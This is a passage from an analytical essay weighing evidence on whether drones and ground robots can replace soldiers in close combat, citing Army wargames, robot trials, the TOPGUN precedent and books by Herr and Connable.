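The US Army tried something similar in a computer simulation at Fort Benning, Georgia, in September 2019. A platoon of 40 soldiers had to drive out a company of about 120, a job the army would normally give to a battalion of over 600. Human players commanded both sides and knew only what their simulated troops could have known. *The 10x Tank Platoon* (Maciuba, 2025) reports that the platoon repeatedly failed and suffered heavy losses with ordinary equipment, but won every time without losing a soldier when it had dozens of drones and ground robots. Maciuba helped run the army's robotics program at Fort Benning,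 so he had an interest in the result.

By the square law, 40 men need to be nine times as effective as their enemies to draw with 120. The planners had aimed for ten times, and a student group at the Naval Postgraduate School concluded from the data that the robots had achieved it. But the platoon could hit the enemy from 5,000 meters instead of 500, and its soldiers never fired their own weapons, so the fight it won was not the kind the square law describes.

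The simulation's assumptions favored the robots. Breaking Defense's *AI & Robots Crush Foes In Army Wargame* (2019) reports that the technology did not exist yet. A team of people stood in for the artificial intelligence, reading the sensor data and texting the commander what it meant. The defenders also could not shoot the drones down, an advantage the article describes as unlikely against an army like Russia's.

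It is also unclear how much the ground robots contributed. Captain Philip Belanger, who led the platoon, said that in the first run his drones found the enemy but could not kill them until the ground vehicles caught up. The student group found that the platoon did better with more armed drones and loitering munitions, but that a 30-millimeter cannon on a ground robot made no difference. The two accounts may be compatible, because ground robots also carried and launched the drones.

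Trials with real machines have been less dramatic. In April 2026, Bell's brigade used robots to breach a mock enemy position in Louisiana. Two drones simulated an attack on the enemy's jammers. Then 25 more arrived in five waves, some to attack bunkers and vehicles and others to drop smoke. Two ground robots brought up 28-pound explosive charges to clear the mines and wire, and the infantry went in after that. Bell called it a success but said the ground robots needed to be sturdier so they wouldn't get stuck. Each drone had its own operator, but Bell wants one person to fly 15 to 30.

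The U.S. Army has found the same shortage of people elsewhere. In 2024, a platoon with four robotic vehicles started with two crewed vehicles to control them and learned that it needed a third crewed vehicle, according to the Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*.

A direct comparison would be more useful. Mashack, An and Walz (2026), in *From manned breach to robotic maneuver*, describe one at Camp Grayling, Michigan, between engineers breaching an obstacle the traditional way and engineers using robots. The army planned to compare time, fuel, manpower and effectiveness, but the three officers give no results.

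None of these trials set soldiers against robots alone, and that contest may never be common, because a skilled soldier who is losing will use a robot if he has one. *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (DefenseScoop, 2026) describes an example from an exercise. By the first day, Lieutenant Nicholas LeClair had lost two of his armored vehicles and had only one left, plus a few men on foot. He told DefenseScoop that his team set up a drone in a corner of the valley and kept destroying enemy vehicles as they drove past.

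### Holding ground, dealing with people and mending machines

The skeptics' most familiar reply is that somebody has to hold the ground afterwards, and even the robot that guarded a Ukrainian crossroads for six weeks relied on a crew. Holding ground also means dealing with the people who live there. Herr cites the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. One of the helicopters crashed almost at once. The men had to protect themselves without killing unarmed women and children. Neighbors began to approach the compound, and after the shooting the men still had to collect computers and files. Herr argues that people on the spot can also talk to residents and prisoners much better than a machine could.

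This argument is strong for occupying a town but weaker for taking it, since a robot force could win the battle and still leave its army unable to govern the town. Some of Herr's evidence is also out of date. He expected most of the gaps between people and computers to remain in 2030, and mentioned that image recognition could not reliably pick out a traffic light from a moving car, which self-driving cars can now do.

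Machines also need people to look after them. Herr says that hundreds of people support each mission of a large military drone, from mechanics to analysts. That does not count against robots as much as it seems to, because human armies have long tails as well. In a simple model of MacKay's, each fighter becomes more effective in proportion to the number of people supporting him. If P of N people fight, the force's strength is then proportional to

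P(N − P)

which is greatest when half of them fight and half support. A robot army full of mechanics might be perfectly well organized. But the mechanics would be human, and an enemy who reached them could stop the robots without fighting them.

Herr's best point is that people who predict robot armies often predict devastating cyberattacks as well, and the two forecasts conflict. The better the hackers, the more dangerous it is to depend on machines that nobody is watching. In 2009 the press reported that Iraqi insurgents had used $26 software to watch the video from American Predator drones, because the signal was not encrypted.

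He also tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported a handful of American nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing, so he declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The story is a good reason to keep a person near the controls, but it has nothing to do with bodily skill, since Petrov was judging a report.

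### The missiles that were supposed to end dogfighting

The skeptics have a historical precedent. In the 1960s, American planners expected radar and guided missiles to settle air battles before the pilots got close to each other. The Navy and the Air Force largely stopped teaching specialized air combat tactics and bought a fighter, the F-4, with no built-in gun.

The Air Force and the Navy had expected a large advantage over North Vietnam, but in the first half of the air war each lost one aircraft for every two it shot down. By 1969 both were trying to do better. The Air Force blamed the equipment and worked on its missiles and aircraft, while the Navy blamed the training and founded the school known as TOPGUN, where pilots practiced realistic dogfights. From 1970 to 1973, Herr reports, the Navy shot down more than 12 aircraft for each one it lost, while the Air Force did not improve.

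This is better evidence than most historical analogies because two services faced the same enemy and tried different remedies. They flew in different areas and used different missiles, so it wasn't a controlled experiment, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 12 to 2. It shows that a military can give up a skill too early and lose lives as a result.

The TOPGUN precedent doesn't show that dogfighting skill will be needed forever. Missiles improved, and American pilots used them for most of the aircraft they shot down in the 1991 Gulf War. The planners of the 1960s were roughly right about the direction of change, though they got the date wrong. Software also mastered dogfighting, the skill TOPGUN revived, in the simulated contest of 2020. And the Navy's pilots won with missiles as well as training, so the precedent suggests that skilled people with good machines do better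 than people without them.

### Has technology changed close combat before?

Ben Connable, a veteran of the Gulf War and the Iraq War, gathers broader evidence in his book *Ground Combat* (2025), which the Modern War Institute reviewed. It examines 423 cases of ground fighting between 2003 and 2022, along with older battles and a long list of failed forecasts. In the late 1960s, for example, General William Westmoreland expected armies to find and hit enemy forces almost instantly, with computers helping to direct the fire, but the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did not go that way.

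Connable concludes that ground combat has changed very little since the Second World War. Units still break under stress, communications fail, and terrain still limits which weapons an army can use and at what range. He accepts that drones have worked in small attacks, for example on short stretches of trench. But they can be jammed, often miss, and add weight to an infantryman's pack. They have not yet let an army break through on a large scale.

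The study is a good reason to doubt claims of a revolution in close combat, but it is limited as evidence about robots because its cases end in 2022, two years before the ground robots attacked at Lyptsi. It measures how little earlier inventions changed close combat, and nearly all of those inventions still needed a soldier to carry them into the building. A machine that goes in instead of the soldier is a different kind of change, and we can't learn much about it from 423 fights without such machines.

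Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, apply similar reasoning to Ukraine. Salinas also wrote the review of Connable's book, so this is not an independent source. They compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they say dominated because the states that had trained disciplined infantry had collapsed. When the Swiss produced good infantry again, the knights lost. They argue that drones do so well in Ukraine because Russia could not coordinate its infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft, and so got stuck in fixed positions. They expect that a well-led army that kept moving would overrun the drone pilots and reduce their drones to "deadly nuisances".

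The order of events gives Salinas and LeVay some support, since the Russian advance on Kyiv failed in early 2022, before small attack drones became common. But the cause may also run the other way, because if drones hit anything that moves, even a well-trained army may have to dig in. Salinas and LeVay acknowledge that only a year earlier they saw drones as a revolution, and that high losses and attrition might come to define modern war after all. Their argument depends on what would happen if two large forces with drones met on the move, before either could dig in, and they note that this has not happened yet.
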